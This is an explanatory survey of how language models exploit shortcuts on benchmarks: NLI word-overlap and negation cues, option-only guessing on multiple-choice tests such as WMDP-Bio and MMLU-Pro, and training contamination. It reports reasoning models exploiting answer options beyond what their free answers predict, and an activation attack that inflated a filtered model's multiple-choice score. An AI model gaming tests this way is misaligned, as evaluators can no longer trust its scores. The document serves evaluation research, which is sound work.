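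A model's MNLI score is not enough to tell which strategy it has learned. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared copies of BERT with similar MNLI scores. On pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic fails, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. RoBERTa, a later model that resembles BERT but had more initial training, does better on HANS. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) measured accuracy on all of HANS at 74.5% for RoBERTa and 52.4% for BERT.

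New datasets can have the same weakness. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of knowledge about Southeast Asian cultures, reports how well a guesser does using only word overlap. The guesser labels the pairs with the most overlap "entailment", those in the middle "contradiction" and those with the least "neutral". Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 57% on the unfiltered items and 40% on the hard set left after filtering.

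### Taking away the words a reader needs

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, examined whether large language models can also succeed using only such cues. They tested eight, along with encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are smaller transformers that choose a label instead of writing text. Each of their 19 perturbations deletes a class of words, keeps only certain classes, shuffles the words or removes the premise. Without its nouns, the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" becomes "A is not taking for any of her". People find many such items difficult or impossible to label, but the word "not" is still a cue for contradiction.

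Besides MNLI and other benchmarks, the experiments included ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. Models score lower on intact ANLI items, so comparing losses in percentage points is misleading. OLMo 3 7B, a small model with public training data, loses about 17 points on both MNLI and ANLI when the nouns are removed. It starts about 54 points above chance on MNLI but only about 20 above on ANLI, so on ANLI it loses nearly all of its margin above chance.

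Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore measure the share of above-chance performance that a system retains:

R = 100 × (perturbed score − chance) ÷ (clean score − chance).

On MNLI, RoBERTa scores 87.8% on intact items and 72.8% on items without nouns. Chance level with three labels is 33.3%, so R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) ÷ (87.8 − 33.3) = 72. An R of 100 means no loss of accuracy, and an R of 0 means that accuracy falls to chance level.

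This calculation first requires a second correction, because language models given damaged text often choose the same answer for nearly every question, even when their scores for the possible answers still differ in informative ways. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives one answer to 87% of MNLI items, compared with 52% when the text is intact. Its raw accuracy on this damaged text implies that it retains 22% of its above-chance performance.

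To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtract each answer's average score over all items with the same perturbation, then pick the answer with the highest corrected score. Suppose a model scores one item 2.0 for entailment, 3.0 for neutral and 1.0 for contradiction, so its raw answer is "neutral". If its averages over all those items are 1.0, 3.2 and 0.9, the corrected scores are 1.0, −0.2 and 0.1, and its answer becomes "entailment". The correction does not use the right answers, but it treats any overall preference as a bias, which is reasonable when the labels are about equally common, as in MNLI. With this correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro retains 49%.

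The table gives R without nouns. The ANLI column is an average over that benchmark's three rounds.

| System | MNLI | ANLI | Answers corrected for bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72 | 24 | No |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | Yes |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | No |
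| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43 | 38 | No |

Every system that answers directly retains 36–72% on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. The lowest MNLI figure, for Mistral Large 3, may be an underestimate, because that model returns no answer scores, so its bias is uncorrected. Size makes little difference, as the two OLMo models show. A lack of training on ANLI doesn't explain the gap between the two datasets, since the version of RoBERTa tested on ANLI had been trained on it and still retained only 24%.

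Shuffling the words had a similar effect. The four models with downloadable weights retained 32–52% on MNLI and at most 27% on any round of ANLI. Shuffling makes it impossible to tell whether the actor paid the judge or the judge paid the actor, but it doesn't change the word overlap between the sentences.

Keeping only nouns and verbs removes adjectives, adverbs and function words such as "no", "not" and "because". The six language models with corrected scores then retain 30–38% on MNLI, less than they retain without nouns. Putting back the adverbs, which include "not" and "never", raises the four downloadable models to 49–59%. This fits the idea that negation words work as cues in MNLI. But "not" also changes a sentence's meaning, so deleting it removes legitimate information as well as a cue.

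### Separating cues from difficulty

ANLI's items are harder than MNLI's, as well as having different cues, and a harder inference may depend on every word. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore also made comparisons within MNLI. Like Gururangan and colleagues, they trained a classifier on hypotheses alone and called the items it labelled correctly "easy". If cues help models answer correctly when words are missing, accuracy should fall less on easy items than on hard ones, as long as the cues remain.

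That happened in three of the eight language models. Without nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones, OLMo 3 7B lost 4.0 less and Qwen3.8-27B lost 2.0 less. With the premise removed, the difference was 17 to 18 points for the OLMo models. When only nouns and verbs remained, all three models lost more on easy items than on hard ones, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. Results from the other five models gave little support. Without nouns, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference under any perturbation.

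A model may also recognise an old benchmark item from its training data, even with words missing. Three indicators of such exposure showed no link with robustness, but 368 new items, written after the models' training data were collected, provide better evidence. The premises come from Wikipedia text that did not exist before September 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses in two styles, one following MNLI's instructions and examples, the other avoiding well-known cues such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended answers, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only those where every label matched the intended one. This left 168 MNLI-style and 148 cue-free items, plus 52 pairs of sentences from different versions of the same Wikipedia article.

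The classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses labelled 65.5% of the MNLI-style items correctly and 41.9% of the cue-free ones, so the two styles differed in their cues. The table shows how much of their above-chance performance the models retained.

| Perturbation | MNLI-style items | Cue-free items |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed (8 models) | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs kept (7 models) | 42–59% | 62–74% |

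Every model retained more of its performance on MNLI-style items than on the other style when the nouns were removed, and every model tested without function words retained less. Memory cannot explain this, because no model had seen the items. A general difference in difficulty cannot explain it either, because the same style would then have done worse both times. Among the MNLI-style items, removing nouns lowered scores by 11 to 28 points less on easy items than on hard ones. The difference was statistically reliable in seven of the eight models, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, which had not shown the effect on MNLI itself.

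The reversal could also occur without any model using a shortcut, if the cue-free hypotheses put more of their meaning into nouns. Performance on them would then fall more when the nouns are removed and less when only nouns and verbs remain. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so the styles do differ in other ways. Most items had a single annotator, and none of the annotators was a native English speaker.

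"Cue-free" here means free of the best-known cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes NLI datasets whose hypotheses were written by language models. A BERT classifier trained on those hypotheses alone, without the premises, reached 86–96% accuracy. A classifier trained on MNLI would not detect cues that are specific to the models that wrote the new items.

### The model that reasons first

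Grok 4.7, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, is the exception on the older benchmarks. It retains 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI without nouns. On intact text, it does better on ANLI (77.9%) than on MNLI (71.8%). Reasoning may lead a model to rely less on surface cues, but the evidence for this is weak.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested only one reasoning model, Grok 4.7, on 400 items per task. Sampling error alone gives its MNLI figure a margin of about 13 points either way. Grok 4.7 also returns no answer scores, so they could not correct its bias. Without that correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gap between the benchmarks might have disappeared too, because its uncorrected 22% on MNLI is lower than its corrected 25% on ANLI. On the fresh items, Grok 4.7 retained 50% on the MNLI-style items and 42% on the cue-free ones, much like the other models.

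Its low score on intact MNLI items may have a different cause. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that when the formally valid answer conflicts with an everyday reading, reasoning models tend to give the formal answer and other models tend to give the everyday one. MNLI's labels reflect crowd workers' judgement, so a model that interprets items more strictly could score lower without being worse at inference.

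### What a model does with an intact item

All eight language models scored 93–98% on the cue-free items when the text was intact, so they can evidently draw these inferences without the familiar cues. MNLI is a poor test of that ability because a system that relies on cues can also do well on it. The perturbations show what models can do with the words that are left. A model may work from the meaning when it has the whole text and rely on cues only when words are missing.

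Ravuru and Srivastava test whether a classifier uses a suspected cue in otherwise normal text. A language model rewrites a sentence pair to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the sentences. If the classifier relies on the cue, it then gives a lower probability to the label associated with that cue. Of the ten cues they found in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. A cue can be strong in the data and still have little influence on a model. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of the associated label were ten times higher when the pattern was present.

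Some of the evidence that larger models rely on word overlap comes from tests with metaphors. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) tested models on NLI pairs in which one sentence contains a metaphor. In most of their datasets, the other sentence is the same except that the metaphor is replaced, so the two share most of their words. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language. If metaphor were the main difficulty, the literal versions should have been easier, but Qwen2.5-72B's average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 85.9%. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length affect performance more than metaphor does. Some of the drop could also come from rewrites that changed the meaning and made the original label wrong.

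A model can also answer without the premise by using what it already knows. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested five models on yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical question set, after removing the evidence passages. The models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, although a classifier trained on the wording of the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer. The models probably relied on prior knowledge, which is a shortcut only if the test is meant to measure how well they read evidence.

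The same may be true of ANLI, which draws heavily on Wikipedia. With the premise removed, GPT-4o retained 37% on ANLI but only 26% on MNLI. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) paired hypotheses with random premises that did not entail them. Models were still more likely to answer "entailment" when they classified the hypothesis as something stated in their training text.

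Word overlap can also distort how a test is scored. Some evaluation tools judge whether two texts mean the same thing by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence, a paraphrase of it and a third sentence with similar words but a different meaning. At every depth of the network, the models' internal representations sometimes placed the third sentence closer to the original than the paraphrase was. Even models trained to compare meanings had trouble when only an attribute or a relation had changed, such as who did what to whom. Rizwan and colleagues also found that common measures for grading summaries give more weight to matching the reference summary's wording than its meaning. An evaluator who grades written answers in this way may give a high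 mark to a wrong answer that repeats the right words.

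## How can a model choose the right option without seeing the question?

A multiple-choice test lists the right answer among wrong options, called distractors. The right answer often differs from the distractors in ways unrelated to the subject. A model that uses these differences can choose well without seeing the question, much as classifiers could often label a hypothesis without its premise.

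### How options give themselves away

Here are four invented options whose question is missing:

- It rises.
- It falls.
- It stays constant until someone opens the lid, then falls slowly as the sample cools.
- It doubles.

A model can beat chance by picking the longest option. Question writers add conditions and details to make the right answer true, and wrong options don't need them. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge, compared with 25% expected by chance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported 46% in *Deep Ignorance*. The figures may differ because the two papers measured length or settled ties differently. Two experts from different organisations had checked every WMDP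 question, so expert review doesn't reliably remove this cue.

Another shortcut is to choose options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B", which are usually correct when they appear in WMDP-Bio. Farrell and colleagues found that a small model, gemma-2b-it, tended to choose them whatever the other options were. It even chose "All of the above" when that was listed first.

A model may also find the right answer because it is the odd one out. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a school science question about the best way to demonstrate a certain kind of reaction. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A Gemini model that saw only the options correctly chose the car engine, reasoning that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with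 a gas stove, which is also correct but belongs in a kitchen too, the model chose a wrong option.

Some distractors (wrong options) are implausible, and a model can eliminate them without knowing the answer. Others differ in style from the right answer because someone else wrote them. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra distractors, raising the number of options from four to ten. This lowers the score expected from guessing, but it can also make the right answer stand out because the language model did not write it.

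### Training a model on the options alone

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately a model can answer using only such differences. They took Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. If a benchmark came with a training set, they used it. Otherwise they trained on half of the test and measured accuracy on the other half.

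The last column of the table gives the share of items that the model must have answered correctly from the options alone, assuming it guessed at random on the rest: (accuracy − chance) ÷ (100 − chance).

| Benchmark | Chance level (%) | Accuracy from options alone (%) | Implied share settled from the options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
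| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |

MMLU-Pro is more vulnerable to this shortcut than MMLU, despite its ten options. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, with items selected to be harder for models to answer from the options alone. After fine-tuning, options-only accuracy still reached 93%, higher than on HellaSwag itself. TruthfulQA v2 was also revised to counter a shortcut. Its options were cut to two after outside researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well on the four-option version.

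Models don't usually get this training before they are tested. From the options alone, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro without fine-tuning and 41% with it. Like hypothesis-only scores in NLI, the fine-tuned score is better evidence about the test than about any particular model.

### Do models use these cues when they can see the question?

In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a set of 820 commonsense questions to expose models that rely too heavily on the answer options. They tested 12 models and found no sign of this reliance when the models had both the question and the options.

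Models that reason at length before answering may be different. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. If a model answers a share *F* of the questions correctly in its own words, blind guessing among *k* options on the rest would already raise its score somewhat. Raman and colleagues call any further gain from the options "exploitation":

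exploitation = multiple-choice accuracy − [*F* + (1 − *F*) ÷ *k*].

A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly without seeing the options would be expected to score 70% on a four-option version by guessing at random on the rest. If it scores 80%, its exploitation is the 10-point difference.

Large models that reasoned after seeing the options did much better than their free answers would predict. When models reasoned before seeing the options and then had to choose one immediately, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their free-answer performance. Evaluators can't run this control cleanly on models built to reason, because those models reason again once they see the options. Raman and colleagues therefore added the option "No other option is correct" to every question and made it the right answer in one question out of *k*. This made elimination riskier and narrowed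 the gap between reasoning models and others. Harder distractors did not reliably reduce exploitation of the options, and increased it in some models.

Besides picking up on stylistic cues, models can exploit the options by using them to check their work. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models often work out an answer first and try again if it is not among the options. This corrects some mistakes, but users of real products rarely supply a list that contains the right answer.

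Scores on free answers also depend on how strict the grading is. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested agents that search through a video to answer questions about it. On EgoSchema, one of their six benchmarks, an agent chose the right option 81.0% of the time. When it answered in its own words, two language models that compared its answers with the right option accepted only 18.2% and 24.2% of them. But when another model matched the same free answers to the nearest option, it chose the right one for 72.8% of them. Most of the gap therefore came from the strictness of the grading, although the matching model could also have used cues in the options.

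Piercy and colleagues also showed the agent the options only after it had finished its search. It scored 80.8%, almost the same as when it had them from the start, so the options did little to improve its search on this benchmark. They could still have helped it when it chose an answer.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative to multiple choice. The model being tested sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model then receives the question, that answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. The second model doesn't have to solve the problem itself, which makes its task easier than judging an answer without a reference.

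They tested the method on difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark where a program can check free-form answers by fixed rules. The table shows how well each way of grading one model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with that program. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
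| Answer matching by a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Options hidden, most probable one counts as the answer | 0.07 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, the model had picked the right option but could not produce the right answer. The fourth method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which questions the model had solved, so an evaluator should not rely on the total score.

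No program can check the answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so people graded them. When recent models graded the answers, they agreed with the human graders about as well as the human graders agreed with each other. Scores on GPQA-Diamond were more than 20% lower when models answered without options than with multiple choice, and the ranking of models changed on both benchmarks. Removing the options did not raise the cost, because models write longer answers when they have options to consider.

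But many existing questions can't be converted. "Which of these is the most stable?" has no answer without the list, and other questions have several good answers. When Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a single, clear answer, they lost more than half, and the remainder leaned towards science and mathematics. The high agreement they reported was measured on this selected set, and they didn't test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers at once. The choice of grader also affects the score. On NExT-QA, another of Piercy and colleagues' video benchmarks, two grading models accepted 63.2% and 54.0% of the same free answers.

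### How guessable is a test of hazardous knowledge?

O'Brien and colleagues needed to know how much of a WMDP-Bio score reflects knowledge. They had trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats removed. If the models trained on the filtered text could still guess the right answers, their scores would hide the filter's effect.

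Three other models received WMDP's answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.67% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%, about twice the chance level. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, because its training data reportedly end in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

All three models got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right. If their successes had been independent, we would expect about 179 (1,273 × 0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012), so the same questions were evidently easy for all three. O'Brien and colleagues classed these 405 as open to shortcuts, removed them, and called the remaining 868 questions WMDP-Bio Robust.

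The models guess less accurately on the smaller set, but they still get some answers right, because a question stays in the set even if two of the three models guessed it correctly. Llama 3.3's 54.67% amounts to 696 right answers, of which 405 were on removed questions. The other 291 are 33.5% of the 868 questions that remain. The same calculation gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2.

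O'Brien and colleagues then scored their own models on both groups, this time with the questions included.

| Training text | 405 removed questions (%) | 868 remaining questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.33 | 43.20 |
| Weak filter | 56.79 | 33.87 |
| Strong filter | 49.14 | 34.68 |

The unfiltered model correctly answered 297 of the guessable questions that were removed and 375 of the others, for a total of 672 out of 1,273, or 52.79%. Without the guessable questions, its score is 43.20%, so its margin above chance shrinks from about 28 percentage points to 18.

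### Did the guessers know some biology?

Filtering biology out of the training text with the strong filter lowered the score on the 405 questions by 24.2 points, from 73.33% to 49.14%. It lowered the score on the other 868 by only 8.5 points, from 43.20% to 34.68%. If models answered the 405 questions from length and phrasing alone, the filter should hardly have affected their scores on them.

Some of that contrast arises because the unfiltered model scored further above chance on the easier questions, so its score had further to fall. With the strong filter, the model kept 50% of its above-chance margin on the removed questions and 53% on the others, a nearly equal proportional loss. With the weak filter, it kept 66% and 49%. By either measure, knowledge of biology seems to have helped a good deal on the questions that O'Brien and colleagues removed.

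The scores suggest that a model can also succeed without the question by knowing which option is true, though O'Brien and colleagues do not draw this inference themselves. If three options contain false statements about viruses and one contains a true statement, a model that knows virology can pick the true one without reading the question. Removing every item that models can answer this way would remove easy questions along with flawed ones. The evidence is indirect because the scores come from models that could see the questions, while three other models did the guessing. A direct test would give the filtered and unfiltered models the options alone.

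The filter may also have made the model less familiar with how biologists write, and so less able to use stylistic cues. Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports this possibility. They had a language model rewrite biology papers with false information, then trained filtered models on the altered papers. The models' scores on hazardous knowledge often went up. False texts should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that exposure to biological language helped the models exploit the test. A lack of practice with multiple choice is a less likely explanation for the filter's effect, because training a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other fields raised its score on the 868 questions by only about 2 points.

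*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) showed that models can sometimes work out the question from the answer options, and found no evidence that memorisation alone explains how they choose without seeing it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger later read 180 explanations that reasoning models gave for their choices on a school science test. Some explanations used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false options or reconstructed the question. When a model tried to reconstruct the question, its reconstruction matched the original in 83% of cases where it chose the right option, compared with 9% where it chose wrongly. The explanations passed several consistency checks, but they may not reflect how the models really chose.

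*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice questions, reports that models score much higher on items they can also answer from the options alone, but slightly lower on items where the toolkit detects an actual shortcut. Removing every guessable item may therefore lower a score mainly by making the test harder. It would be safer to read the guessable items and rewrite the flawed ones, as with the car engine and the gas stove.

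Shuffling the options does not solve the problem. Farrell and colleagues counted a question as known only if gemma-2b-it answered it correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, which left 172 of the 1,273 questions. When the question was removed, the model still answered 39 of these 172 correctly in all 24 orders. Shuffling exposes a model that favours option A, but not one that favours the longest option, because changing the order doesn't change which option is longest.

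### WMDP-Bio without listed options

O'Brien and colleagues also made a version that hides the options from the model. For each of the four possible answers, they place the question and that answer in the prompt and calculate how probable the model finds the answer's words. For an answer of *n* tokens,

score = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens).

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Without dividing by *n*, long answers would be at a disadvantage, because every additional token lowers the total. The model never sees the four answers together, so it can't pick the longest or the odd one out.

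On this version, the filtered models scored at about chance level. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked a filtered model by altering its internal activity to make it give right answers. Its multiple-choice score rose surprisingly far, but its score without listed options did not. They suspect the attack taught the model a general way of handling multiple-choice questions. An evaluator with only the multiple-choice scores might have concluded that the hazardous knowledge was still in the model.

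There is weak evidence of the same problem in the cybersecurity part of WMDP. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (2025) describes attempts to remove knowledge from a model and then recover it with an attack. In its analysis of guessable questions, the longest option was correct in 11 of the 21 questions (52%) where the attack raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven. With so few questions, this difference could easily be chance.

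To hide the options, O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 questions that make sense only with a list, which left 1,076. The method also gives the model no chance to reason before answering, and it rewards familiar wording as well as truth, so a correct answer in unusual words can score lower than a false one in a common phrase. In Chandak and colleagues' comparison on MATH, this kind of scoring was almost unrelated to whether the model could solve the problem (π = 0.07). It may suit short factual answers better than mathematics, but a score at chance level is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge unless a model that has it scores well on the same version.

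### Biology tests that make guessing harder

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which appeared in 2025. Its questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories and exclude explicitly hazardous material. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes it as much more informative about real-world risk than WMDP, partly because it tests practical know-how that experts seldom write down.

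The test's format also makes guessing difficult. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each question comes with four to ten statements, any number of which may be correct. The model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Flipping a coin for each of *n* statements succeeds with probability 1 ÷ 2ⁿ, which is 6.3% for four statements and 0.1% for ten. Elimination is also less useful, because rejecting all the other statements does not prove that the last one is correct.

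Weak cues help little when a model must judge every statement correctly to get a question right. If it judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets a question with *n* statements right with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that used wording cues to judge about 60% of statements correctly would get only about 3% (0.6⁷) of seven-statement questions right. Strong cues could still matter, and an evaluator can look for them by presenting the statements without the question.

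Requiring every statement in a question to be judged correctly also hides partial knowledge. Human experts scored 21.1% on the 107 VCT questions that need no image. If each question has seven statements, experts could get that score while judging 80% of statements correctly, because 0.8⁷ is about 21%. Reflection's model Beam scored 52%, which would correspond to about 91% of statements. A low VCT score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge than a low score on an ordinary test.

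Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how much question format may affect scores. Meta wrote two sets of questions on laboratory work with biological agents. The four models it tested scored 69.5–76.5% on the set with one correct option per question and 28.7–42.2% on the set with several. The two sets contain different questions, so the format may not explain the entire gap. In the same report, Meta's own model scored 78.1% on WMDP-Bio and 23.8% on the text-only VCT questions, for which the report lists an expert score of 22%.

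SecureBio's later tests include the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which use the same all-or-nothing rule, and World-Class Biology, which has no answer options. Models write their own answers to its 96 questions about research scenarios. For each question, experts listed what an answer must contain and which errors would disqualify it. Reflection had three language models grade the answers against these lists and accepted the majority verdict. Beam scored 37.9%, compared with a reference score of 14% for biologists with doctorates. A model can't pick an option for its phrasing in this format, but the score depends on the graders, and refusals count as wrong answers unless evaluators report them separately. Beam refused 4.9% of the time and scored 39.8% on the questions it answered.

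*ABC-Bench* (2026) goes further and gives agents biological tasks to carry out with software tools. RAND used both multiple-choice and open-ended questions to test whether agents can select suitable tools for biological design. SecureBio also keeps its three newer tests private, according to its *2025 in Review*. This makes it less likely that a model has already seen the questions in training, but it doesn't fix badly written options.

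## How much do memorised test items raise a score, and how can that be shown?

Training contamination is the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data. Private tests such as SecureBio's reduce the risk of it, but most benchmarks are public. The effect of contamination ranges from nothing measurable to almost the entire score, so evaluators have to find out whether a model saw the items and how much that raised its score.

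### What a model may remember

One problem in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems from 2021, asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. A model may have memorised the wording, so that it can complete the problem from its first few words. It may have memorised the answer, 624 pages. It may have been trained on a close paraphrase, such as one in which Ana posts 5-page reports to three clients. If a test uses existing documents, a model may have learned the source text, such as a Wikipedia article, without having seen the question about it.

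These kinds of exposure affect scores differently. Seeing only the wording of a question does not give a model the answer. A model that remembers only "624" will fail when the question gives James three friends. One that practised on Ana's reports may answer correctly for any number of friends. Evaluators can easily mistake evidence of one kind of exposure for evidence of another.

### Searching the training data

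If a developer has published the training data, an evaluator can search it for the test items. Evaluators usually look for n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens) that appear in both. Thirteen is a common length, because shorter phrases turn up by chance in any large collection of text.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of OLMo 2 for two 13-grams from each part (premise and hypothesis) of their inference items. They found the premises of 72% of the items in ANLI's first round, but only 21% of MNLI's. In both datasets, they found only 1–4% of the long hypotheses. ANLI's premises come from Wikipedia, so the model had been trained on many of the source articles but few of the test items. Searching for the premises alone would have made ANLI look heavily contaminated.

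Exact search also misses rewordings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that differ in wording from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. They turned about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text into lists of numbers that represent meaning, retrieved the closest matches to each test item, and used a language model to judge whether each match posed the same task. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the programming problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The best standard filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

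MBPP's exercises include tasks such as flattening a nested list, which any large collection of code is likely to contain, so these duplicates are not necessarily leaked test items. But the researchers also found that data for Olmo 3's later training contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

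### Asking for the missing words

Most leading developers do not publish their training data, so evaluators have to look for signs in the model's output that it has seen the test items. One method is to hide a word in a test item and ask the model to supply it.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that Qwen3.8-27B recovered 43–70% of the hidden words in tasks with pairs of sentences. The model could often copy the hidden word from the other sentence instead of remembering it. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%. This stricter rule made no difference on single-sentence tasks, where there was no second sentence to copy from. Even the lower rate is not a measure of memory, because the model can guess many words from context.

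In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each mathematics problem and counted how often the models completed the rest exactly. Evaluators also need a baseline for how often a model would guess the rest correctly, which they can get from similar text that the model cannot have seen.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
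| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen's ability to complete the text of truncated problems disappears on the two 2025 sets, which are newer than the model. Qwen correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. A model that answers correctly without the whole question has probably memorised the solution as well as the wording.

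The result depends on how much of each problem the prompt includes. Given 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed 5 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, presumably because so little was left to guess. The result for MinervaMath, an older set, may mean that the model had not seen those problems, or that it had seen them too rarely to reproduce them from memory.

### Measuring how probable the model finds an item

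Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to its training text. A detector can therefore compare how probable the model finds a test item with how probable it finds text it has not seen. Simple versions average over all tokens. Min-K% uses only the least probable ones, because unseen text usually contains a few surprising words. Min-K%++ first adjusts for how predictable each position is:

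adjusted score = (log P(token) − *μ*) ÷ *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the log probabilities of the possible next tokens, weighted by how likely the model finds them. The detector then averages the lowest *K*% of these scores, and a higher result suggests exposure.

In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiment, OLMo 3 32B had its highest Min-K%++ scores, about −1.05, on the first two rounds of ANLI. Its scores on the other tasks ranged from −1.49 to −2.25. The Wikipedia premises in the two ANLI rounds often appeared in the training data, so Min-K%++ was apparently detecting the model's familiarity with the articles.

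The result also depends on the comparison texts. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted how often sentences from books appeared in public training data, then tested how well a model's average loss separated those sentences from unseen ones. The measure, AUC, is the chance that this loss-based detector ranks a random training sentence above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

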